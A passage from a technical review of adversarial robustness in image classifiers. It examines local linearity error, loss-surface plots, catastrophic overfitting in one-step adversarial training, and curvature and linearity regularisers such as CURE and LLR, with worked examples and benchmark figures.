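Mustafa and colleagues find the worst direction by gradient ascent on ‖Hv‖ and report that 10 steps are enough. Even the exact top eigenvector describes only one image. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, used Lanczos iteration to compute top eigenvectors for CIFAR networks with a backdoor. An attacker had added a small mark to some training images and mislabelled them, so that the network would later assign the attacker's chosen class to any image with the mark. The mark became visible in the top eigenvector only when the attacker had altered enough of the training data, but the backdoor already worked with fewer altered images.

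### The local linearity error

The largest error of the linear prediction within the attacker's limit, which Qin and colleagues use in their bound on the loss, is the local linearity error:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δᵀ∇L(x) |

The bound follows by adding and subtracting the linear term. For every permitted δ,

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇L(x)| + γ(ε, x)

In the one-input model with loss log(1 + exp(−wx)), w = 10 and x = 0.1, an attacker who can change x by up to 0.1 can raise the loss by 0.380. The gradient accounts for 0.269 of this, and γ is the remaining 0.111. The advantage of γ over slope and curvature is clearer when the model is confident. At x = 1, the slope and curvature are almost zero, but an attacker who can change x by up to 1 can reach the decision boundary, and γ is 0.69.

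The maximum has no formula, so Qin and colleagues search for it with 50 steps of PGD. The gradient of the error with respect to δ is, up to sign, ∇L(x + δ) − ∇L(x), the same difference that appears in the Hessian-vector product. This difference is zero at δ = 0, so a search that started there could not move. In training, they start from a random δ. The search requires about 51 gradient computations per image.

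The largest error a search finds can be smaller than the true maximum, γ, but never larger, so the bound is no longer guaranteed when the search result replaces γ. The risk of underestimating γ is greatest on very jagged surfaces, where gradient searches work worst. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reduces computation by using the error at a single perturbation, which can be much smaller than the maximum.

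A small γ does not in general mean a flat loss, because a steep straight line has no linearity error at all. With cross-entropy, however, the softmax ties slope and bending together. Qin and colleagues prove that

|δᵀ∇L(x)| ≤ √( (2/p_y) · (γ + e) )

where p_y is the probability of the true class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation that they use in the proof. If e is negligible and γ is 0.1, the first-order term is at most 0.47 when p_y is 0.9, but it may be as large as 2 when p_y is 0.05. So a small γ says a good deal about the slope at images the model classifies confidently and correctly, and much less about images it gets wrong.

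### Pictures of the loss

Many papers support a claim of flatness with a surface plot of the loss as the image moves by different amounts along two chosen directions. A 41 by 41 grid needs 1,681 forward passes and no gradients beyond those used to choose the directions. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) uses the gradient and a random direction. Liu (2025), in *AdaGAT*, uses an adversarial direction and a random one whose entries are each 1 or −1. Liu calls this standard practice and takes a visibly flatter surface as a sign of robustness.

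These plots can show irregular shapes that a single number would not. Qin and colleagues plotted the loss around one CIFAR-10 test image for networks trained against one- or two-step attacks and found highly jagged surfaces. But a plot covers only two directions in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space, usually around one or a few images that the researchers picked. Its appearance also depends on the scale of the axes.

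The loss curves very little along a random direction. Suppose again that the Hessian has one eigenvalue of 10. A full 8/255 attack has a Euclidean length of 1.74. Over that distance, the quadratic term raises the loss by about 15 along the top eigenvector and by about 0.005 on average along a random direction. *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) plots the loss along a single random Gaussian direction. Such a plot mainly shows how the model reacts to noise, which is a much weaker test than an attack.

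Flatness also depends on which loss is measured. Chen and colleagues studied saliency maps, which mark the pixels a prediction depends on, and defined an explanation loss as the distance between a model's map and a target map chosen by an attacker. Raising the TRADES penalty weight from 0 to 10 increased robust accuracy from 0% to 34.87%, but the explanation loss surfaces showed no clear difference in flatness. A network can therefore become more robust without every function of its input becoming visibly flatter.

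### How the prediction changes the reading

The gradient of the cross-entropy has two factors, and only one of them describes the network's sensitivity to its input. The formula in the first section multiplies the gradient of each logit z_i by the loss's derivative with respect to that logit, which is p_i, minus 1 if i is the true class. Let p be the vector of probabilities and y the vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, so that these derivatives form the vector p − y. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, a matrix with one row per class and one column per colour value, whose entries say how much each logit changes with each value. By the chain rule,

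∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y)

J describes the network's sensitivity, and p − y is its prediction error. The network gave the cat photograph from the first section probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 for cat, dog and ship, so the prediction error has length 0.08. If the true label were dog, the length would be 1.34, although the image, the network and J would be the same.

The Hessian also depends on the prediction:

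H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + the sum over classes of (p_i − y_i)∇²z_i

In a ReLU network, the last term is zero away from the kinks. In a smooth network, it multiplies each logit's curvature by its prediction error, so the same curvature contributes more at images the model gets wrong. Granziol's formula for the squared loss has a matching term.

A two-class example shows how large the effect can be. Let z now be the true class's logit minus the other class's, and suppose that moving the image one unit in the most sensitive direction changes z by one unit. The two-class formulas in the previous section then give a slope of 1 − p and a curvature of p(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

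| Logit gap z | p | Loss | Slope | Curvature | Curvature divided by slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.05 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 0.05 |

The slope grows by a factor of 20 from the top row to the bottom row, while the sensitivity of the logits stays the same. The curvature peaks at the decision boundary and then returns to its starting value, so measuring curvature only before and after such a change would show no difference.

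Training on new classes pushes down the logits of the old ones, which lowers the network's confidence in the correct class for old images. This alone can make the loss around those images steeper, so a steeper loss is weak evidence that the network has become more sensitive to its input. The same caution applies to GF and HF, the distances that Cho and colleagues compute between a model's gradients or Hessians at two stages of training.

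Averaging the slope over a test set can hide how much of it comes from misclassified images. If 90% of the images have z = 3 and 10% have z = −3, the average slope is 0.138, and the misclassified 10% account for 69% of it. If half the images are misclassified, the average is 0.5. With two classes, comparing images at equal loss avoids this, because equal losses mean equal probabilities, so any difference in slope must come from J. With more classes, it removes much of the effect but not all, because the remaining probability can be split differently among the wrong classes.

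### Dividing out the scale

The ratio that Srinivas and colleagues use to separate curvature from slope is

C(x) = ‖H‖₂ / (‖∇L(x)‖ + a small constant)

Here ‖H‖₂ is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. The normalised curvature C is roughly the relative change in the gradient per unit of distance. When C is 100, a step of 0.01 in the worst direction can change the gradient by about its own length. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, penalising the slope reduced the average size of the Hessian by a factor of 7.8 but reduced C only by a factor of 3, from 271 to 89. Much of the apparent gain in linearity was therefore a by-product of smaller gradients. Penalising slope and curvature together reduced C to 25.

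They also found that slopes and Hessians were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, whereas C differed by only 2.5% for the ordinary network. They leave the reason open, but the prediction error, p − y, is a likely cause. It is close to zero on training images that a network fits almost perfectly, but this network misclassified 23% of the test images. As p approaches 1, the slope and Hessian both shrink with 1 − p, but their ratio, C, does not.

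That ratio still depends on the prediction. In the two-class example it equals p, so it falls from 0.95 to 0.05 as the model goes from confidently right to confidently wrong, and the loss looks very linear around an image that the network has forgotten. Rescaling the loss leaves C unchanged, but multiplying all the logits by ten raises the ratio at z = 0 from 0.5 to 5.

Working with logits directly avoids the softmax but can introduce another problem. Adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can make the gradient of any single logit arbitrarily large. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a related fault in a flatness measure based on a network's last layer. Adding the same vector to every row of that layer's weights does not change the predictions, but it can increase the measure without limit. Opazo fixes this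 by subtracting the average row first. The paper also shows that a robustness guarantee derived from this measure can underestimate an increase in the loss by a factor of more than 210. The guarantee ignores the slope because the average gradient is zero at the end of training, but the gradients at individual images may not be zero.

Differences between logits do not have this fault, because anything added to every logit cancels. In the two-class example, the gradient of the logit gap has length 1 in all three rows of the table, which correctly shows that only the margin has changed. Dividing the gap by the length of its gradient gives the first-order distance c/‖g‖. This ratio falls if the gap shrinks or its gradient grows, so a comparison across tasks needs both the gap and the gradient length.

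## How adversarial training flattens the loss around the data

Adversarial training only lowers the loss at the attacked image. Its min-max formula has no slope or Hessian term, but networks trained this way still end up with a much flatter loss around the data. A Taylor expansion of the loss at the attacked image shows why.

### A penalty on the slope

To first order, the attacker can raise the loss by at most ε‖∇ₓL‖₁. Putting this rise in place of the inner maximization turns adversarial training into

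min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₁ ]

This is ordinary training plus a penalty on the slope, and a larger attack limit makes the penalty heavier.

Adversarial training applies this penalty without computing it. A one-step attack sets δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL), and the trainer then holds δ fixed and differentiates L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the weights. To first order, that loss is L + δᵀ∇ₓL = L + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, so the weight update is the same as with an explicit penalty. An explicit penalty would need double backpropagation, which differentiates the pixel gradient with respect to the weights.

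The first-order account underestimates how strongly adversarial training pushes confident networks toward flatness. In a two-class model with logit gap z = w·x + b, the attacker can lower z by ε‖w‖₁, so the worst-case loss is exactly log(1 + exp(−z + ε‖w‖₁)). If z is 3, ‖w‖₁ is 100 and ε is 8/255, the gap falls by 3.14 and the model misclassifies the image. The loss rises from 0.05 to 0.76, whereas a linear estimate from the slope at the clean image gives only 0.20. Adversarial training minimizes the worst-case loss, so it penalizes a large ‖w‖₁ even where the clean prediction is confident and the slope of the loss is tiny.

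### What further steps add

Write s for sign(∇ₓL). To second order, a one-step attack changes the loss by

ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ + ½ε²sᵀHs

Training can shrink this expression by reducing the slope or the curvature along s. But the expression keeps falling if sᵀHs becomes negative, in which case the loss starts to rise along s and then bends back down. The expression doesn't depend on curvature in other directions.

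A loss with two pixels shows what one step can miss. Let the attacker move each pixel by up to 1, and let the loss change by

r₁ + 0.1r₂ − r₁r₂

The gradient at the image is (1, 0.1), so the one-step attack goes to (1, 1), where the loss has risen by 0.1. PGD with a step size of 0.5 first goes to (0.5, 0.5). The gradient there is (0.5, −0.4), so PGD reverses the direction in which it changes the second pixel, and three more steps take it to (1, −1), where the loss has risen by 1.9. A trainer using the one-step attack therefore has almost nothing to correct, while one using PGD has to lower the loss at (1, −1). Most of the rise there beyond the slope's contribution comes from the curvature term −r₁r₂.

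More generally, the gradient after a small step δ is about ∇ₓL + Hδ, so each later step depends on the curvature along the earlier steps. Training against multi-step attacks reduces the curvature that an attacker can use. Consistent with this, Qin and colleagues measured linearity errors about a hundred times larger after training with one or two attack steps than with four or more.

### Curvature before and after

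In 2018 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for this change directly. They trained ResNet-18 networks in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They then fine-tuned each network on adversarial examples from DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. Fine-tuning lasted 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Starting with trained networks let them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from other effects of training on them from scratch.

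They compared the eigenvalues of the input Hessian, averaged over 100 random test images, before and after fine-tuning. The few large eigenvalues shrank dramatically on both datasets. In plots of the decision regions, the boundaries became straighter and farther from the image.

The curvature probably fell because the logits became less sensitive to the pixels, rather than because the model became less confident. Adversarial training usually does make models less confident, but in the two-class formula H = p(1 − p)wwᵀ, lower confidence in a correct prediction makes p(1 − p) larger. That alone would raise the curvature at most correctly classified images.

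This experiment covers one architecture and shows only that curvature fell as robustness rose. Later work found a similar contrast in networks trained from scratch. *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how linear the loss was over 30 epochs of training on CIFAR-10. The loss stayed close to linear under 10-step adversarial training but not under one-step training.

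### Why weak and strong attacks become almost equal

The flattening also shows up in how much an attacker gains from extra steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network before and after fine-tuning, with a limit of 4/255:

| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
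| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Increasing the attack from one step to 20 lowered the original network's accuracy by 37.8 percentage points and the fine-tuned network's by only 4.1. If the loss were exactly linear inside the box, the gradient would have the same sign everywhere. Every PGD step would then push each colour value the same way until it reached its limit, and PGD would finish in the same corner as the one-step attack. With slight curvature, the sign changes mainly at colour values where the gradient was already close to zero, and those values contribute little to the loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the result somewhat paradoxical, because a simple attack fools the more robust network almost as often as a complex attack does.

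A small gap between weak and strong gradient attacks can also come from gradient masking, which makes both fail, so it is better evidence of flatness when other kinds of attack give a similar accuracy. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty training methods with the same architecture and settings. With perturbations limited to 8/255, their PGD-trained network with averaged weights kept 55.05% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 10 PGD steps and 54.17% under 50. AutoAttack, which uses a more varied set of attacks, reduced it to 50.49%.

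### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step adversarial training takes much less computation than training against PGD, but it can fail abruptly. In catastrophic overfitting, a network that was becoming robust loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks, often within a single epoch, even though the training data haven't changed. The network still resists the one-step attack used in training.

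Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, linked this failure to the loss surface with a measure they call gradient alignment:

the average of cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) )

Here η is a random change within the attacker's limit. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear inside the box and about 0 if the gradients at nearby points are almost perpendicular. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against one-step attacks with a limit of 8/255, and it collapsed around epoch 23:

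| On test images | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under the one-step attack | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, the average loss that PGD reached was never more than 1.05 times the loss that the one-step attack reached, so the one-step attack was solving the inner problem well. It already did so when training began. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a sufficiently wide one-layer convolutional network with random weights has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5, and their untrained ResNet-18 had 0.85.

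They then reproduced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which amplifies pixel noise. Even faint noise switched on many of its ReLU units and changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero brought the alignment back up from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

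#### Shorter attacks and random starts

Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that a random starting point helps one-step training because it makes the average attack shorter, and the linear approximation is better over shorter distances. With early stopping, one-step training without randomness but with a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255 reached a robust accuracy of 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. Researchers had thought that a random start prevented the collapse by making the attacks more varied. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced the final PGD attack into a corner of the box, where every colour value has moved by the full limit. Training still worked, with a robust accuracy of 50.64% compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training. Random starts also only postponed the collapse, raising the largest limit at which one-step training worked from 6/255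 to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was 0%.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, likewise attribute the benefit of input noise to better local linearity rather than to more varied training images. The earlier *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) reports, from experiments on a simple network, that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but is not necessary.

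#### What gradient alignment leaves out

Gradient alignment compares directions only, so a steep loss can have perfect alignment. It also misses some of the curvature. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, study a closely related cosine, between the gradient at the start of a one-step attack and the gradient at its end. For a small step α along a direction v, they show that

1 − cosine ≈ (α²/2) · ‖the part of Hv perpendicular to g‖² / ‖g‖²

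where g is the gradient at the start. Bending along the gradient itself drops out. In the two-class linear model the gradient and the Hessian both lie along w, so the cosine is 1 however sharply the softmax bends the loss. An alignment of 0.95 therefore does not prove that the curvature is small, although a fall to 0.05 does show that the loss has stopped being close to linear.

#### The order of events

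One-step training already computes both gradients in this cosine, so Teymourian and colleagues could track it batch by batch with almost no extra computation. In one run it began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under one-step attacks and accuracy under PGD visibly separated. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found a longer warning period by comparing the direction of the training attack with that of a PGD attack. The cosine between them fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and robust accuracy fell only after that. In both studies the loss became less linear before the network became easy to attack. This order is consistent with the first change causing the second, but a common cause could also produce it.

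The collapse was also uneven across images. Pan followed 1,000 validation images and found that those with the smallest margin between logits tended to fail first. A second, independently trained network failed on the images in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.48).

During the collapse, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. A running average of the weights stayed robust. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from this average to the collapsed network, recomputing the one-step attack along the way. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy. So the training loss can stay nearly flat along a path in weight space while the network loses its flatness in input space.

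Pan infers that the weights drift because the training loss does not pull them back. That explanation is weaker for plain one-step training, which is where Pan made these measurements. In that case, as Pan acknowledges, the drift has a consistent direction, and resetting the weights to their average does not prevent the collapse.

#### A surface that bends back

After the collapse, some one-step attacks reduce the loss. A negative sᵀHs would have this effect if it were large enough in magnitude. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the resulting inputs abnormal adversarial examples and finds that a few of them appear before the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues saw the same distortion when they varied the length of the one-step attack on a collapsed network. Accuracy was unexpectedly high at a step of 6/255 but dropped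 sharply at 2/255. The network had learned to resist attacks of about the length used in training, but shorter ones could still fool it.

Testing such a network only with attacks that take few gradient steps can make it look robust. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, but ten-step PGD succeeded against the model.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a different explanation, in which the network overfits to the training attack as it would to a backdoor trigger. This could explain why accuracy under one-step attacks sometimes exceeds clean accuracy. It is also compatible with the network becoming less locally linear, because a network that responds strongly to a faint pattern must change its output a lot over a short distance. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial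 Training* (2025) adds that the collapsed network has almost completely forgotten the features shared by several classes.

#### Where the remedies stand

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse in their CIFAR-10 experiments but made one-step training about three times slower. In 2024 Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed ELLE, which avoids double backpropagation. It picks two random points in the box and a third on the line between them, then penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value predicted by linear interpolation between the losses at the first two. Training took 6.29 minutes with ELLE, 15.89 with GradAlign and 5.06 with neither. They reported no collapse with ELLE, even with large perturbation limits and long training schedules for which earlier methods had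 failed.

ELLE did less well in Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, it averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which would be consistent with two robust networks and one that had collapsed. The same three networks averaged 50.74% under 10-step PGD. Other one-step methods did better. One of them, LIET, reached 49.99% under AutoAttack with little variation, close to the 50.49% reached by PGD training with averaged weights, and took 37% of the time.

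Adversarial training methods that work on CIFAR-10 can fail on other images. Teymourian and colleagues tested several methods on PathMNIST, a medical dataset, and two that work on CIFAR-10 scored below 2% under AutoAttack. Their own method, SORA, scored 35.54%. SORA shortens the attack step when the loss curves downward along the attack direction s = sign(g), where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. To second order, a step of length α along s changes the loss by α‖g‖₁ + ½α²sᵀHs, where H is the Hessian. If sᵀHs is negative, the increase peaks at α = ‖g‖₁/|sᵀHs|, and a longer step raises the loss less. SORA estimates this length from gradients that training has already computed. It used the longest permitted step almost throughout training on CIFAR-10 but kept adjusting the length on PathMNIST.

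The collapse can happen without new classes, so researchers who use one-step attacks while training a model in stages would have to rule it out before concluding that new classes made the loss less flat.

### What activation functions contribute

The network's own units also affect how much curvature remains after adversarial training. Singla and colleagues consider a two-layer network f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), where σ is the activation function. Its input Hessian is

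W₁ᵀ diag(σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) W₁

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For given weights, a smaller second derivative σ″ means less curvature. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks followed this pattern, with larger top eigenvalues on test images for smooth activations that bend more sharply.

They trained with 10-step PGD and tested with 20 steps, both at 8/255. On CIFAR-10 the robust accuracies were:

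| Activation | Largest σ″ | Training images, end | Test images, end | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT, x·tanh(x) | 2.0 | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% |
| ReLU | undefined at the kink | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% |
| GeLU | 0.8 | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% |
| SiLU, x·sigmoid(x) | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% |

Switching from ReLU to SiLU cut the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images from 33 points to 7, but it did this by lowering accuracy on the training images, and test accuracy hardly changed. The benefit was clearer on CIFAR-100, where long training causes robust overfitting. This is a gradual decline in robust test accuracy, distinct from the sudden collapse of one-step training. The ReLU network fell from 25.91% at its best checkpoint to 18.81% at the end, while the SiLU network fell only from 25.82% to 24.29%. Singla and colleagues saw the same effect with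 LeakyReLU, which keeps its kink but can make the change of slope smaller, so smoothness was not essential.

Low-curvature activations therefore made it less important when the final checkpoint was taken, but did not raise the best robust accuracy on either dataset. These results date from 2021, and Pan and Yao's 2026 comparison still used ResNet-18, which normally has ReLU units, for both CIFAR datasets.

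## Whether flatness itself makes a model robust

Adversarial training flattens a network's loss and makes the network harder to attack, so comparing a network before and after it can't show whether one change causes the other. A better test is to flatten the loss another way and then attack the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this with a training method called CURE (curvature regularisation), and their networks became much more robust. But some ways of flattening the loss leave a network exactly as easy to attack as before.

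### Penalising curvature

CURE starts with an ordinarily trained network and fine-tunes it with a penalty on curvature. Ideally the penalty would be the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the input Hessian, but estimating that takes many gradients per image. CURE therefore uses a single direction, the vector z of length 1 along the signs of the gradient, because the loss tends to bend sharply that way. For each training image x, the trainer computes the gradient, moves a distance h along z, computes the gradient again and penalises the squared difference. The network minimises

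L(x) + λ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned for 20 epochs, with λ = 4 for a ResNet-18 and λ = 8 for a WideResNet, a larger network. They raised h steadily from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and then held it there. The penalty takes two backward passes per update, while a strong training attack takes about ten. Unlike adversarial training, CURE uses only the gradient at the shifted image, not the loss.

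On CIFAR-10, under 20 steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255, the accuracies were:

| Training | ResNet-18, attacked | WideResNet, attacked | ResNet-18, clean | WideResNet, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| CURE | 36.3% | 41.4% | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Adversarial training | 43.7% | 45.8% | 79.4% | 87.3% |

CURE also raised robust accuracy on SVHN from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with 33% for adversarial training. After CURE, the eigenvalues of the network's input Hessian were very similar to those of an adversarially fine-tuned network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that adversarial training works by lowering curvature.

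That conclusion depends on the robustness being real. A penalty on gradients could easily make them less useful to PGD without making the network robust, so the WideResNet was also tested with other attacks. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 40 or 100 lowered its accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. Its accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, which needs no gradients and works from the loss at randomly shifted images.

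Croce and Hein later tested the CURE networks independently with AutoAttack. They measured accuracies of 38.50% for the WideResNet and 33.70% for the ResNet-18, 2.9 and 2.6 points below the published figures. The Mądry model, which had ordinary adversarial training, lost 3.0 points in the same evaluation. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, left the two CURE networks at 47.69% and 43.46%, so it was weaker than the attacks that followed the gradient. If the networks' gradients were badly masked, one would expect Square Attack to be stronger, as it was against the defence that scored 89.48% under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy but 35.82% under Square Attack alone.

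So CURE does make networks robust, which is good evidence that a flatter loss produces robustness but weaker evidence that low curvature does so by itself. In the two-class linear model, the gradient is −(1 − p)w, and the penalty is ‖w‖² times the squared change in p between the two points. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking w, which also reduces the slope. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tracked curvature during fine-tuning but not slope, and in the CIFAR-100 experiments of Srinivas and colleagues, the slope penalty brought most of the gain.

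Mustafa and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of curvature by adding a curvature penalty to an existing slope penalty. In a small test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing, a model trained with both penalties was more robust than one trained with the slope penalty alone. Adversarial training still worked better against smaller perturbations.

### Penalising departures from a straight line

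Qin and colleagues penalise the local linearity error γ, which is the largest error of the linear prediction within the attacker's limit. Their local linearity regulariser (LLR) minimises

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*ᵀ∇L(x)|

where δ* is the permitted change at which the linear prediction is furthest off. The trainer searches for δ* by gradient steps, as in adversarial training, but needs far fewer of them. The last term penalises the slope in that direction. In theory a small γ is enough, and Qin and colleagues found that penalising γ without the slope term did work, although the slope term helped on some datasets.

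They compared LLR with other methods on CIFAR-10, using one WideResNet design with smooth softplus units for all of them. Their strongest attack tries every wrong class in turn:

| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

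Stronger attacks lowered accuracy by 8 points for the adversarially trained network and by only 3 points each for the LLR and CURE networks. Qin and colleagues' reimplementation of CURE also did much better than the published version, which scored 37.57% under the same strongest attack. They attribute the improvement in their reimplementations largely to the learning-rate schedule. This fits an earlier suggestion by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that a poor choice of settings might explain part of CURE's shortfall.

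A deeper LLR network scored 52.81% in Qin and colleagues' own tests, which used up to 200 iterations and 180 restarts. Croce and Hein measured 52.84% with AutoAttack, which lowered the reported accuracy of the other 48 models in their main evaluation. The network ranked fifth among 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255. Two of the four models ahead of it used extra training data, and one used pre-training. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, LLR reached 47% at a limit of 4/255 and trained five times faster than adversarial training.

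These rankings date from 2019 and 2020. ELLE, a newer linearity penalty, gave unstable results in Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark, but it is designed for one-step training, so those results are only weak evidence about LLR or CURE.

LLR is a stronger defence than CURE, but it is a weaker test of whether flatness itself makes a model robust. Its γ contains L(x + δ*), the loss at a changed image, so training can shrink γ by lowering that loss directly, much as adversarial training does.

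### Flat at the image and steep beyond it

Rescaling the logits flattens the loss at an image without making the model any more robust. Suppose an attacker moves an image a distance t along a line, and the true class's logit exceeds the other class's by s(1 − 2t), where s is a scale factor. The model changes its answer at t = 0.5 for every positive s, but the loss along the line depends heavily on s:

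| Distance t | Loss with s = 1 | Loss with s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.00005 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 (boundary) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.97 | 5.01 |

Raising s from 1 to 10 cuts the slope at the image from 0.54 to 0.0009. Slope and curvature at the image therefore cannot distinguish this form of gradient masking from real robustness.

Croce and Hein found a case of this in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. The gradient of the cross-entropy was zero for almost every colour value, and a version of PGD that used this loss lowered the model's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. A similar attack lowered it to 41.16% with a loss that divides the logit gap by another difference between logits, which cancels the scale. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack also exposed much of the weakness.

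Checking a short distance from the image catches this kind of masking but can miss others. For example, a network might first round each colour value to the nearest multiple of 16. A value of 100 becomes 96, and raising it has no effect until it passes 104, when the rounded value jumps to 112. The gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so the difference between the two gradients, and therefore CURE's penalty, is also zero. Yet an attacker who may change each value by 8 can change the rounded value by 16. The local linearity error does reflect the jump, because it depends on the loss itself, but a gradient search for that error would fail just as PGD does.

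Masking can also occur without flatness, as in the jagged loss surfaces that Qin and colleagues saw after training against one- or two-step attacks. The gradient on these surfaces is large, but its direction is useless to the attacker.

Small gradients can therefore mean that a network is robust, or only that an attack fails to find its adversarial examples. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) discusses both possibilities for networks that are nearly constant around their training data. Small gradients make adversarial examples harder for PGD to find, but an attacker with a better search can still find any that exist. In some settings, a low enough total variation (a measure of how much the function changes over the data) also guarantees that there are no adversarial examples within a given distance.

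### Flatness in the last layer's weights

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, used the same rescaling on real networks. They wanted to know whether flat minima protect a network, so the flatness they study is in weight space. It concerns the last weight matrix W, which turns the network's features φ(x), the numbers in its penultimate layer, into logits. Their measure, relative sharpness, multiplies ‖W‖² by the trace of the Hessian of the loss with respect to W. For cross-entropy they derive a simple formula:

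κ = ‖W‖² · ‖φ(x)‖² · (the sum over classes of p_i(1 − p_i))

A small κ means a flat loss. The true label does not appear in the formula, so κ does not depend on whether the model is right. For the cat photograph in the first section, the sum over classes is 0.12, and it would still be 0.12 if the true label were dog. The sum would be 0.67 if the model gave all three classes equal probability.

#### What the theorem guarantees

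Their theorem connects this quantity to changes in the image. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor, which is the most that the features can move per unit of movement in the image. If the image moves by at most δ, the features move by at most Lδ. Because W multiplies the features, one can treat their movement as a change to W with the features held fixed, and flatness in W then limits how far the loss can rise. For k classes and m features, with a feature vector of length at least r, the rise is at most

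(L²δ²/2r²) · κ + (kmL⁶/24r³) · δ³

The second term does not contain κ, so even κ = 0 guarantees safety only up to a finite distance. If the model can tolerate a rise of τ, that distance is

(r/L²) · (24τ/km)^(1/3)

With 10 classes, 512 features, r = 1 and τ = 0.6, the bound is 0.14 for L = 1 but only 0.0014 for L = 10. A flat last layer therefore helps little if the layers before it amplify small changes. Walter and colleagues use the bound, which they do not present as a tight guarantee, to argue that flatness gives only local robustness.

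The bound also assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which removes the first-order term. For a single image, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to W is (p − y)φᵀ, which is zero only if the model gives the true class a probability of exactly 1. In that case κ is also zero. For real images, the bound must include the first-order term, which can be large when the model misclassifies the image. Opazo raised the same problem about a guarantee based on the last layer.

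#### What happens along an attack

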